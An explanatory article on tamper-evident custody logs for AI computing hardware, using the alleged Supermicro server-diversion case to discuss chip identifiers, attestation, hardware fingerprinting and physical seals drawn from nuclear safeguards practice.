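# Tamper-evident custody logs for AI computing hardware

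## What a custody log has to connect, and why labels are not enough

A custody log for AI hardware is an ordered record of who has held each chip or server, where it was and what state it was in, from manufacture to destruction. Each entry describes one custody event, such as a shipment, receipt, installation, repair or resale. The custodian is the party responsible for the hardware at a given time. A verifier is a regulator, auditor or treaty inspector who does not have to trust the custodian. A log is tamper-evident if a verifier can detect later changes to it, even if the log cannot prevent them.

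Tamper evidence can let a verifier establish that nobody has changed an entry since it was written, but not whether the entry was true at the time. An American export case from 2026 shows how much deception this still allows.

### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men with ties to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The company is not a defendant (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

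The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the allegations. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many of these servers were assembled in the United States, then shipped to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1. Prosecutors allege that a logistics firm then sent servers to China in unmarked boxes, without the export licence that American law requires. They estimate that the US-assembled servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone were worth at least roughly $510 million.

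As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly responded by staging thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Some of the replicas stood in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that in December, Sun and a broker staged some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, this time with serial number labels and in the manufacturer's boxes.

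No jury has heard the case yet. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that Sun will be sentenced in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The same article reports that a review led by Supermicro's board found no evidence that the current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme.

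Suppose an auditor checks the label on each box in such a warehouse against a list of serial numbers. If every number has a matching label, the auditor has shown that the labels in the building match the list, but the servers could be in another country. Making the list tamper-evident would not have helped by itself. According to the prosecutors, Company-1 did receive the servers, so an entry for the receipt would have been true when written, and nobody would have needed to alter it later. The log would have lacked an entry for the servers' onward journey to China.

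Labels can also mislead when the hardware is genuine. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes a separate case in which prosecutors charged a New York man, Fanyue Gong, with having workers replace the labels on Nvidia chips with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the work in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. An inspector looking for Nvidia labels would have missed the relabeled chips.

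### From chip to cluster

"Hardware" covers several objects, one inside another, and a log has to identify which of them it tracks. The smallest is the chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) in AI, which does the arithmetic of training or running a model. A manufacturer mounts chips on a module or board, often together with a general-purpose processor (CPU). Modules go into a server, and servers go into a rack, a cabinet with shared power, cooling and network switches. A network joins racks into a cluster.

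Supermicro's datasheet for its GB200 NVL72 rack, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, lists 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in 18 compute trays, with two "superchip" modules per tray. A compute tray takes the place of a server in these racks. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*, which describes the later GB300 version, treats the tray as the building block of the whole system. For larger installations, Nvidia's *Appendix B* gives counts for up to eight racks.

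| Level | Example | GPUs inside |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | One Blackwell GPU | 1 |
| Module | "Superchip" board, with one CPU | 2 |
| Server | Compute tray | 4 |
| Rack | NVL72 cabinet, 18 trays | 72 |
| Cluster | Eight racks, 144 trays | 576 |

Newer clusters are bigger. According to NVIDIA, a standard cluster design for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, joins 14 racks and 1,008 GPUs, and the company's specifications for a 100-megawatt site list about 40,000 GPUs. At 72 GPUs to a rack, a log for that site would need about 556 records if it tracked racks and about 40,000 if it tracked individual GPUs.

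A log that records only racks takes less work to keep but is much easier to defeat, because a custodian could remove the valuable chips without contradicting any entry. Legitimate maintenance also moves chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that the Rubin racks have a cable-free tray design that lets technicians swap components much faster than before. When a technician moves one Blackwell tray to another rack, four GPUs and two CPUs move with it. A useful log therefore has to record each chip's module, tray and rack, and a repair has to produce an entry for everything that moved.

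Several firms handle a chip before it reaches a rack. Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, describes the usual sequence: design mostly in the United States, fabrication at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, assembly by equipment makers, and then sale through a network of resellers. A log that begins with the finished server omits the chip's first custodians.

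### Who would want such a log

Before they release the next shipment, compliance staff at an exporter such as Supermicro need to know whether the customer is the real end user and whether the goods already delivered are still where the customer claims to keep them. A regulator enforcing export rules has much the same questions about many exporters, and must also consider that someone inside the exporting company may be helping the buyer.

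A cloud company is itself a custodian. When a tray arrives, the company wants to know whether it is the one that left the factory and whether anyone opened it on the way. It also wants to know which parts came back from repair. If it buys second-hand, it has reason to ask about earlier owners too. For example, Nvidia gives no service or support to systems unlawfully diverted to China, according to a spokesperson cited in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026). A good log would also let the cloud company show a regulator that its hardware had never left the building.

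States that had agreed on limits to AI development would want to find undeclared computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this search into two tasks. The first is to verify that the parties account for all use of known data centres, and the second is to verify that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for violations. Custody logs help mostly with the second task. If the log covers every chip that left the factories, the chips to look for are those that are neither found at a declared site nor recorded as destroyed.

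These users differ a good deal in how much error they can tolerate. Baker and colleagues consider agreements on the use of thousands of chips over several months, where a few dozen missing chips would hardly matter, but that many do matter to an export regulator. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of just 32 chips in Atlanta, in another of the smuggling cases that Covering Katy News describes.

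### Hash, signature, certificate and challenge

Four standard tools of cryptography do most of the work in a tamper-evident log.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit of a serial number in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A verifier who recorded the hash of a log entry last year can therefore check whether the entry has changed by computing its hash again and comparing the two.

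A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can check that a text is exactly what the holder of the secret key signed. The signature identifies who vouched for an entry and makes the entry harder for them to disown, but the entry can still be false.

A public key is a long number, and the verifier has to know whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a public key belongs to a particular company, person or device. A chip maker can issue a certificate for every chip it produces, and the verifier then needs only the maker's public key to check them. The verifier has to trust the maker, including to protect its secret signing key, because a thief who stole that key could issue certificates for chips that do not exist.

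In a random challenge, a verifier sends a device a new, unpredictable number and asks it to sign the number. Nobody could have known the number in advance, so a recording of an earlier answer will not work. A correct answer shows that the secret key is available now, but not where it is, because a device in the room could forward the number to a machine elsewhere and pass back the reply. Many AI chips hold a device key that can answer such challenges. A non-working replica has no such key and would fail. However, a genuine server must be powered on to answer, so the method is hard to use in a warehouse full of boxed stock.

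### Two meanings of "seal"

People who work on custody use "seal" for two different things. A physical seal is a device or marking that shows whether someone has opened a box, server or rack. An integrity seal is a hash of a custody event, with a signature and a time stamp, that shows whether someone has changed the record of that event.

A physical seal on a crate and an integrity seal on its shipping record cannot replace each other. A thief who opens the crate breaks only the physical seal, and a clerk who rewrites the record breaks only the integrity seal. Both seals can also be intact when the record is false, because they only reveal changes made after the box was closed and the entry was written. A replica in a sealed box, with a signed and time-stamped entry describing it as a working server, would pass both checks.

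### The four links

A verifier relies on four links to conclude that the server being inspected is the one that left the factory two years ago and that its history since then is known. These links connect the machine to its identifier, the identifier to a record, the record to a time, and the record to a later inspection. Different people can break each link, and the Supermicro indictment alleges interference with at least three of them.

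The custodian can break the link between machine and identifier because it physically holds the machine. The staged replicas are the clearest example. The manufacturer could also break this link, by giving two machines the same identity or by keeping a copy of a chip's secret key. A verifier who suspects a state of pressuring its own manufacturers cannot rule out either method.

Whoever writes a log entry can attach false information to an identifier. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents presenting Company-1 as the end user. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* adds that Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it bought. False paperwork can also be simple. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty to smuggling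 Nvidia chips, sent shipping paperwork that falsely described the chips as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy News.

Having both sender and receiver sign every transfer works well if the two have opposing interests, as a seller and a buyer usually do when goods go missing. It would have done little in the case the indictment describes, where executives on the selling and buying sides allegedly worked together, because a false entry would have carried two valid signatures. For a transfer like that, the log needs evidence from someone outside the deal or from the hardware itself.

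The keeper of the log can break the link between record and time by backdating an entry. For example, a keeper who learns that auditors will visit next week could write an entry today, date it last spring, and record that 500 servers moved to another site. A time stamp from an honest independent party prevents this because it establishes the latest time the entry could have been written. It does not prove when the servers moved, or whether they moved at all.

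Inspectors, and anyone who controls what inspectors see, can break the link between the record and a later inspection. The indictment alleges both. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits. Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* that one compliance auditor was allegedly "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers. In the case of the Commerce Department's inspection in December 2025, prosecutors do not accuse the officer of wrongdoing. They allege that Sun and the broker prepared the warehouse beforehand, and that Sun then made false statements to the officer about servers that had already gone to China.

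## Identifying each chip and server

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that replicas with printed serial numbers were used in place of servers that had gone to China. AI hardware has identifiers that are much harder to copy than a label. Software can read identifying numbers from a running machine, and many AI chips hold a device key with a certificate from the manufacturer. Each chip also has a hardware fingerprint, a measurable pattern caused by small manufacturing variations that distinguishes it from other chips of the same model.

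| Identifier | What someone needs in order to copy it | Readable with the power off? |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | A label printer | Yes |
| Number readable by software | Control of the software on the host machine | No |
| Device key with certificate | The secret key itself | No |
| Hardware fingerprint | A way to predict the chip's measurements, or a stolen list of the expected answers | No |

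### Serial numbers

Printed numbers are the only identifiers in the table that an inspector can read in a warehouse full of boxed stock. The label on Nvidia's ConnectX-5 network cards, for example, shows a serial number and a network address, according to the user manual. A log must include these numbers so that staff can find the right box.

NVIDIA's software can also report the serial number of the board that carries a GPU. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_serial* describes this number as "globally unique", and a guide from NVIDIA (2023) shows how to get it with one command. Two GPUs on the same board may share this number, so a log also needs an identifier for each GPU.

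Such numbers reach the verifier through software on the host machine, and whoever controls the host can replace that software with a version that returns any number they like. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's usage counters. A cloud company can still use software-readable numbers to track its own stock, since it has no reason to deceive itself, but a regulator checking the same company should not rely on them.

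### How attestation works

Attestation is a signed statement of a chip's identity and firmware, which the chip generates in response to a fresh challenge. The host passes the statement along but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

Nvidia publishes few details of how its chips do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process for the H100, a GPU from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, partly by intercepting calls within Nvidia's software. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the key. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read the key.

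The GPU signs its reports with a second key, called the attestation key, rather than with the burned-in key. It creates the attestation key at startup by combining its secret with measurements, or hashes, of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). A change to the measured firmware therefore produces a different attestation key. The GPU uses the burned-in key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

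The exchange with a verifier then goes as follows:

1. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its device identity. The driver on the host supplies the other three, which lead up to Nvidia's root certificate.
2. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It then checks every signature in the chain and asks Nvidia whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
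3. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, which is a fresh random number.
4. The GPU returns a report signed with its attestation key. The report contains the nonce and 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce in the report is the one it sent.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for that version of the driver and firmware, checks the signature on them, and compares them with the records in the report. If a record does not match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

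In an example from NVIDIA's documentation for its BlueField network processors, the nonce is 256 bits long, so nobody could prepare answers to every possible value in advance. The firmware check matters because flawed firmware can make a device misreport its own state, as the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out. The group is an industry body that writes standards for this kind of hardware security.

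Two of these steps depend on Nvidia being available and honest at the time of the check. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that gives the status of the company's device certificates in real time, and Nvidia runs another service that supplies the reference values. Intel's combined check of an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU returns no result at all if Nvidia's verification service is down. An inspector from a country that distrusts the United States would probably want to hold signed copies of the reference values, though an offline copy of the revocation list would soon be out of date.

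A pass can also cover less than it appears to. *EnclaveX*, a 2026 paper on protected AI computing, reports that an open-source verifier did not fully support the measurements in the report from an H200, a later Hopper GPU, so the test covered only those it supported. A log entry for an attestation should therefore record the result, which software checked it, and which reference values that software used.

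### What a valid answer establishes

If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that something holding that chip's key just signed the nonce and that the reported firmware matched the manufacturer's values.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything a successful check reports, including the hardware model, a unique device identifier, and whether secure boot and debugging facilities are enabled. The list doesn't include the GPU's location, owner or workload. A reply relayed from a GPU elsewhere would therefore pass unless the verifier also times the reply. A GPU also gives the same kind of reply whether its owner is using it or renting it out.

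The verifier also needs to know which identity to expect. Cloud companies can let a customer check a machine's serial number, but the Trusted Computing Group article notes that this reassures the customer only if the company has accurately reported which device should be doing the work. A custody log can supply that expected identity from a source other than the current custodian.

Attestation cannot establish that a chip's key is still only in the original chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) argues that someone with physical access could extract the key and use it elsewhere, so a second identifier that does not depend on a stored key would be useful.

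A log makes some copied identities easy to notice. If a verifier challenges GPUs at two sites simultaneously and receives the same identity from both, at least one site does not have the chip it claims to have. This check works only if both holders of the key answer. If the original chip is in an undeclared building and never responds to a verifier, a copy at the declared site produces no conflict in the log.

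Once someone discovers a copy, the manufacturer can revoke the certificate, but this also affects the genuine chip because both use the same certificate. A cloud company that bought the genuine chip honestly would then own hardware that fails every attestation, and the log would need an entry explaining why.

### Joining chips into servers

Several standards help a log to show which server each chip belongs to.

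IEEE 802.1AR defines how a manufacturer gives a device a permanent identity, consisting of a key and a certificate. An owner can add a local identity. For custody purposes, the permanent identity should stay the same through every sale, while the local one can change with each owner.

DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a Trusted Computing Group standard for creating identities in devices with very little security hardware. The device combines a built-in secret with a hash of its first layer of firmware, and uses the result to derive the key for the next layer. The H100 derives its attestation key similarly. Version 1.1 of the DICE certificate profiles, published in April 2025, includes certificate types for the permanent and local identities of 802.1AR, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting. Equipment that supports 802.1AR can therefore recognise a DICE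 identity.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets one component request certificates and signed measurements from another. The requester is often the server's baseboard management controller, a small computer that supervises the rest of the machine. NVIDIA (2025) lists the commands its devices accept, including separate ones for fetching a certificate, issuing a challenge and collecting measurements. The controller can use NVIDIA's interface to retrieve the certificate chain of each component in the server in turn.

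Some components rely on a separate security chip for signing. In the systems NVIDIA describes, these include the management controller, the CPU's firmware and the NVSwitch chips that connect GPUs. Each security chip reports measurements of itself and of the component it protects. Its signing key identifies only the security chip, so a log should record the security chip and the protected component as a pair, and add a new entry if a repair separates them.

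The server also needs its own identity, which usually comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the main board. *Peacock* (2026), a paper on firmware monitoring, explains that each TPM has a unique key and a certificate from its manufacturer.

A platform certificate links the TPM or another root of trust to a list of the machine's parts. The current specification from the Trusted Computing Group, version 2.1 of January 2026, lets the issuer record each component's manufacturer, model and serial number, and the addresses of network adapters. The server's manufacturer normally issues the first certificate. A reseller or integrator that later changes the machine can issue a "delta" certificate describing the change. A custody log could store these certificates directly, with the original in the manufacture entry and a delta certificate in the entry for each repair.

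Any organisation can issue a platform certificate, so the verifier has to decide whose to accept. A reseller helping to divert hardware could sign a false delta certificate as easily as a false invoice. The component list also contains ordinary serial numbers, which someone still has to match to real parts. NCC Group's *Dell Technologies Secured Component Verification* (2021), an outside security review of Dell's scheme for checking server parts, found that many third-party components could not yet provide strong attestation themselves. A log can reduce this problem by recording the hash of each component's own certificate next to its serial number.

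A parts list describes a server as it was when someone signed the list. To check that a GPU is in the server now, the verifier needs evidence from both machines together. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) presents a prototype in which the server's firmware authenticates its devices through SPDM as it starts, then records the results in the TPM. Each new result changes a stored value as follows, where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings:

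new value = H(old value ‖ H(result))

The new value depends on every earlier result and on their order, so software running later cannot remove a failed check without detection. The verifier asks the TPM to sign the final value and compares it with the value the expected devices would produce.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes another design, in which a program in a protected virtual machine collects the signed reports of all attached GPUs and places them in a field of the CPU's own attestation. The CPU's signature then covers all the reports. The verifier must also check the program's measurements, because an altered program could get the CPU to sign a report from a GPU in a different server.

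Nvidia's attestation results can include identifiers for the connections between a GPU and the NVSwitch chips. A verifier might use them to test whether GPUs recorded as being in one rack connect to the same switches.

Hardware could also enforce these groupings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and will not work in a new combination. The paper cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. Pairing would make such rebuilding harder, but it would also stop a technician from moving a working GPU out of a broken server unless someone had the authority to pair it again.

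### Support in current servers

SPDM is the most widely supported of these standards in current AI hardware. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 and its driver use it. Nvidia also supports it in the NVLink 6 switch chip, the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network adapters, and the BlueField-3 processor, according to the company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

The server maker HPE uses SPDM in its ProLiant Gen12 machines to authenticate supported option cards and check the integrity of components. Tech Field Day, which covers vendors' technical presentations, reports that HPE also checks other companies' components, including GPUs.

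Support for identifying the whole server varies more by manufacturer. HPE introduced platform certificates and factory-installed 802.1AR identities with its ProLiant Gen10 Plus servers, according to InfusionPoints (2021). Dell's specification sheet shows that it offers Secured Component Verification on the PowerEdge XE line for AI. The buyer receives an "as-built" certificate and can use it to compare the delivered server with what Dell assembled at the factory.

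Buyers should check each product and service separately for attestation support. Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service, for example, supports Hopper GPUs but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

Failed checks are also a practical problem in large AI clusters, which need almost all their components to work. The Trusted Computing Group article warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected. Software bugs and faulty connections can make genuine machines fail these checks, so it makes sense to log a failure as an event that needs an explanation, not as immediate proof that someone has swapped a chip.

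### Fingerprint experiments

Some chips can be fingerprinted using circuits, known as physically unclonable functions, that amplify tiny differences in voltage or delay. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a verifier records a chip's responses to certain challenges, then later repeats a challenge and compares the new response with the old one. The chip produces each response when asked and does not keep it in memory, so the fingerprint does not require a stored key.

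Ordinary software can measure similar differences in GPUs that have no such circuit. According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), hardware fingerprints are harder to clone than software-based ones, and are cheaper to deploy but less secure than dedicated security hardware.

Tee and Happel tested a fingerprint on Nvidia's H200. Their program makes processing units across the GPU try to increase a shared counter at the same time. Each unit records the value it reads, which shows its place in the order. The order varies from chip to chip, and the program repeats the process many times to produce a long list of numbers.

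If the fingerprint were fixed, a custodian could record it once and send it again after moving the chip. The program therefore takes a seed, a number that the verifier chooses. The seed determines which thread in each unit takes part in each round and how long it waits, so a new seed gives a new fingerprint. The manufacturer would run the program with many secret seeds before selling a GPU, and the verifier would use up one of those seeds at each check.

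Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. A run took about 2.9 seconds. To compare two fingerprints x and y, they added up the differences between corresponding numbers:

distance = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the reference set and two as the test set. Matching each test run to the nearest reference run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from a pair of test runs identified it every time. In a further test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

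The perfect score comes from a small sample, and its 95% confidence interval extends down to 98.5%. At a site with 40,000 GPUs, an error rate of 1.5% would mean 600 wrong results. The task also differed slightly from an inspector's. Tee and Happel looked for the best match among 24 known GPUs, whereas an inspector with a log has to decide whether a GPU is the one in the record. The inspector would need to choose a cut-off distance, and the error rates would depend on that choice.

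Registering a GPU before sale would take about 100 minutes if a verifier wanted to check it weekly for five years. Those checks would use 260 seeds, and each seed would need eight reference runs of 2.9 seconds.

In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) instead measured memory access times on the L40, a data-centre GPU with 142 active processing units. They timed how long each unit took to fetch data from the L2 cache, a store of fast memory that the units share. The times ranged from about 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on which unit fetched the data and which part of the cache held it.

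They then measured a second L40. The two cards' average times were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 ticks, but the patterns across the units differed enough for a classifier to tell the cards apart every time. Part of the difference may come from the two units that Nvidia disables on each L40. There are only 10,296 ways to choose two units out of 144, so the disabled units alone could not give every card in a large fleet a unique pattern.

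The average time for each unit hardly changed during an hour at full load, but finer details of the timings did. Alpay and Başaran trained a model to recognise which unit had produced a set of timings. When they trained it on an idle card and tested it on a busy one, it was right only 8.5% of the time. Training it on a busy card raised this to 91.4%. A verifier may therefore need reference measurements for a GPU in several operating conditions.

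*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports a longer test, in which an RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours and its pattern again stayed almost constant. Alpay and Alpay also distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, but these are different products, so the result is little evidence that the method can tell apart two cards of the same model.

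Alpay and Alpay's method may be more useful for confirming the type of GPU. It detected no division in the memory system of a V100, a two-way split in the cache of an H200, and two joined dies in a B200. An inspector could use it to catch an older GPU labeled as a newer model, even on hardware without attestation. Alpay and Alpay consider a manufacturer's attestation the stronger method where it is available.

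None of these three studies followed GPUs through years of ageing or tested them systematically across a range of temperatures. Tee and Happel also say researchers still need to check whether fingerprints survive transport and repeated power cycles. A GPU whose fingerprint drifted after two years of heavy use would look like a substitute.

Nobody in these studies tried to imitate a GPU either. The two Alpay studies use fixed measurements of cache timing without a secret seed, so a dishonest host might be able to record the results and replay them. Seeds make this harder, but Tee and Happel acknowledge that an adversary might learn to simulate a GPU well enough to answer a new seed. They suggest developing many different fingerprint programs, so that breaking one would not be enough.

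The reference answers would need protection too, because someone who stole a list of unused seeds and their fingerprints could answer those challenges without having the GPU. A verifier can safely publish a device's certificate, by contrast, because the public key in it does not let anyone answer a challenge.

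## Physical seals and sealed enclosures

A physical seal closes an opening, such as a lid or a door, so that nobody can use the opening without damaging or replacing the seal. It works even on a boxed server or a rack with its power off, whereas a verifier can check a device key or a hardware fingerprint only on a running machine.

Someone who breaks a seal may try to hide the break by attaching another seal that looks the same. Good seals therefore carry a pattern that is hard to reproduce, such as random scratches in metal. Whoever attaches the seal records the pattern, and an inspector later compares the seal with that record. The inspector also has to check the rest of the enclosure, since someone could unscrew a cabinet's back panel and leave the seal on its door intact.

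An intact seal is evidence that the contents of an enclosure have not changed since it was sealed, so the seal's value depends on how well someone checked the contents beforehand. The best time to seal a server is right after a successful attestation. If the seal is still intact a year later, an inspector has good reason to think the same chips are inside and does not need to power on the server to check.

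### Evidence, resistance and response

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes tamper-evident, tamper-resistant and tamper-responding designs by what happens during an attack. A tamper-evident design lets an inspector notice the attack quickly and cheaply but does not stop it. A tamper-resistant design makes the attack too expensive for some attackers. A tamper-responding design detects the attack and reacts, for example by erasing the secret keys inside. Many products combine these properties. A steel cabinet with a numbered seal is both tamper-resistant and tamper-evident, and adding a sensor that erases the keys when the door opens makes it tamper-responding as well.

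A custody log mostly needs tamper evidence, because its users want to find out afterwards whether someone has interfered with the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that tamper evidence deters owners who fear being caught, but not an owner who has decided to leave an agreement openly. To guarantee how such an owner will use the chips, the enclosure would have to disable them before the owner could get past it.

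### Seals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it has used seals for this since the 1960s. Its traditional metal seal is a copper and brass device about the size of a coin. An inspector threads a wire around the item, brings the ends together in the base of the seal and snaps on a cap. The cap and base have unique markings on their inside surfaces, which inspectors record before using the seal. According to the IAEA, an inspector checks the seal by examining the wire and container on site, then cuts the wire and takes it back to headquarters with the seal. Staff there can look at the markings inside.

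This method is cheap and simple, but the inspector leaves the site without a full result and has to attach a new seal each time. The IAEA is gradually replacing the metal seal with one that inspectors can check in place, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors read the newer seal with a handheld device.

Other seals use a loop of optical fibre instead of the wire. In the IAEA's COBRA seal, the loop is a bundle of thin plastic fibres, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random, so light sent through the bundle produces a pattern of bright and dark spots. The inspector photographs this pattern and compares it with an earlier photograph.

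One type of electronic seal continuously sends pulses of light around a fibre loop and records when the loop is opened and for how long, according to the IAEA. Inspectors can open and close the seal repeatedly, so it suits doors that people need to use. The IAEA has begun replacing its older electronic seal with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. By mid-2025 it had installed the new seal at eight facilities in four states and had finished designing a wireless version.

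Some methods use a random pattern in a surface. A reflective particle tag, for example, is a patch of clear acrylic with tiny mineral crystals scattered through it. The crystals reflect light in a speckle pattern that is extremely difficult to duplicate. The inspector has to carefully align the device that reads the pattern. A container's own surface may serve the same purpose. In 2024, inspectors in Canada used a laser mapping system to verify casks of spent nuclear fuel.

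The IAEA verified 25,600 seals in 2022 and 26,000 in 2023. Its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, so they verified fewer than two seals per day on average, alongside their other work. An AI computing site with 40,000 GPUs, at four to a tray, has about 10,000 trays. Checking a seal on every tray once would require more than a third as many verifications as the IAEA does worldwide in a year.

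To reduce this kind of workload, the IAEA now uses laser curtains at some stores of nuclear material. The curtains detect anyone entering a defined area, so inspectors do not have to seal every cask. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed them at five facilities in four states. A laser curtain across an aisle of server racks could replace hundreds of seals, though someone would have to explain every visit by a technician.

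Operators can also do part of the sealing themselves. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* considers a planned Swedish repository for spent fuel, where staff would attach and remove seals about once a day for decades. Sending an inspector every time would be a heavy burden on the IAEA. The IAEA currently allows operators to either attach seals or remove them, but not both, because someone who did both could open a container, change the contents and attach a new seal. A data centre that repairs servers every day would need a similar rule.

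Seals are usually combined with other measures, such as surveillance cameras. The IAEA maintained 1,376 cameras in 2023. Its newer ones have long-lasting batteries and tamper-indicating housings, and IAEA material describes three layers of cryptographic protection for their data. Together, these measures give inspectors what they call "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken chain of verification over time. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* gives North Korea as an example of how a state can break that chain. After North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009, outsiders had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data. Putting the seals back would not have shown what happened in the meantime.

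### Choosing what to seal

AI hardware offers several places for a seal, from the box in which a server travels to the room in which it runs.

| Object with the seal | What an intact seal would miss | When normal work would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping box | A replica that the sender packed, and everything after delivery | On delivery, or earlier if customs officers open the box |
| Server | Removal of the whole server to another building | Each time a technician opens the server |
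| Rack | Removal of the whole rack, unless the seal also ties it to the floor | Each time any server in the rack needs work |
| Caged room | Anything that people with permission to enter do inside | Each time anyone enters |

A seal on a box is easy to maintain because the box stays closed until it arrives. The seal would be most useful between the factory and the first inspection at the data centre. But if the seller and the buyer are working together, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, someone independent of both would have to attach it.

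Larger enclosures need fewer seals but more frequent openings. Suppose that a server has a probability p of needing internal work in a given month, and that servers fail independently. The probability that a technician has to open an enclosure with n servers is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If, for illustration, each server has a 1% chance of needing repair in a given month, a rack of 18 servers has about a 17% chance of being opened that month, and a room of eight such racks has about a 77% chance. People also enter rooms for reasons other than repairs. Even if a site with 10,000 servers sealed each one separately, it would need to replace about 100 seals every month.

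Using seals at two levels would help with some of the gaps in the table. A seal on each server would show whether anyone had opened it during a visit to the room, and an electronic seal on the door would show when visits took place. If the door record shows no visits in a month, the inspector has less reason to suspect that a server left the room that month. If it shows dozens, the inspector would need cameras or a count of the servers.

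### Heat, cables and repairs

Designers of sealed enclosures have mostly worked with devices much smaller and cooler than AI hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that much of the existing research concerns low-power smart cards and microcontrollers, and that researchers have not extensively tested protections on high-performance AI chips.

Petrie and Aarne put the power draw of Nvidia's B200 GPU at up to 1,200 watts. The four in a tray therefore produce up to 4.8 kilowatts of heat, and the 72 in a rack produce up to about 86 kilowatts, not counting the CPUs and switches. An enclosure has to let this heat escape without giving an attacker access to the hardware.

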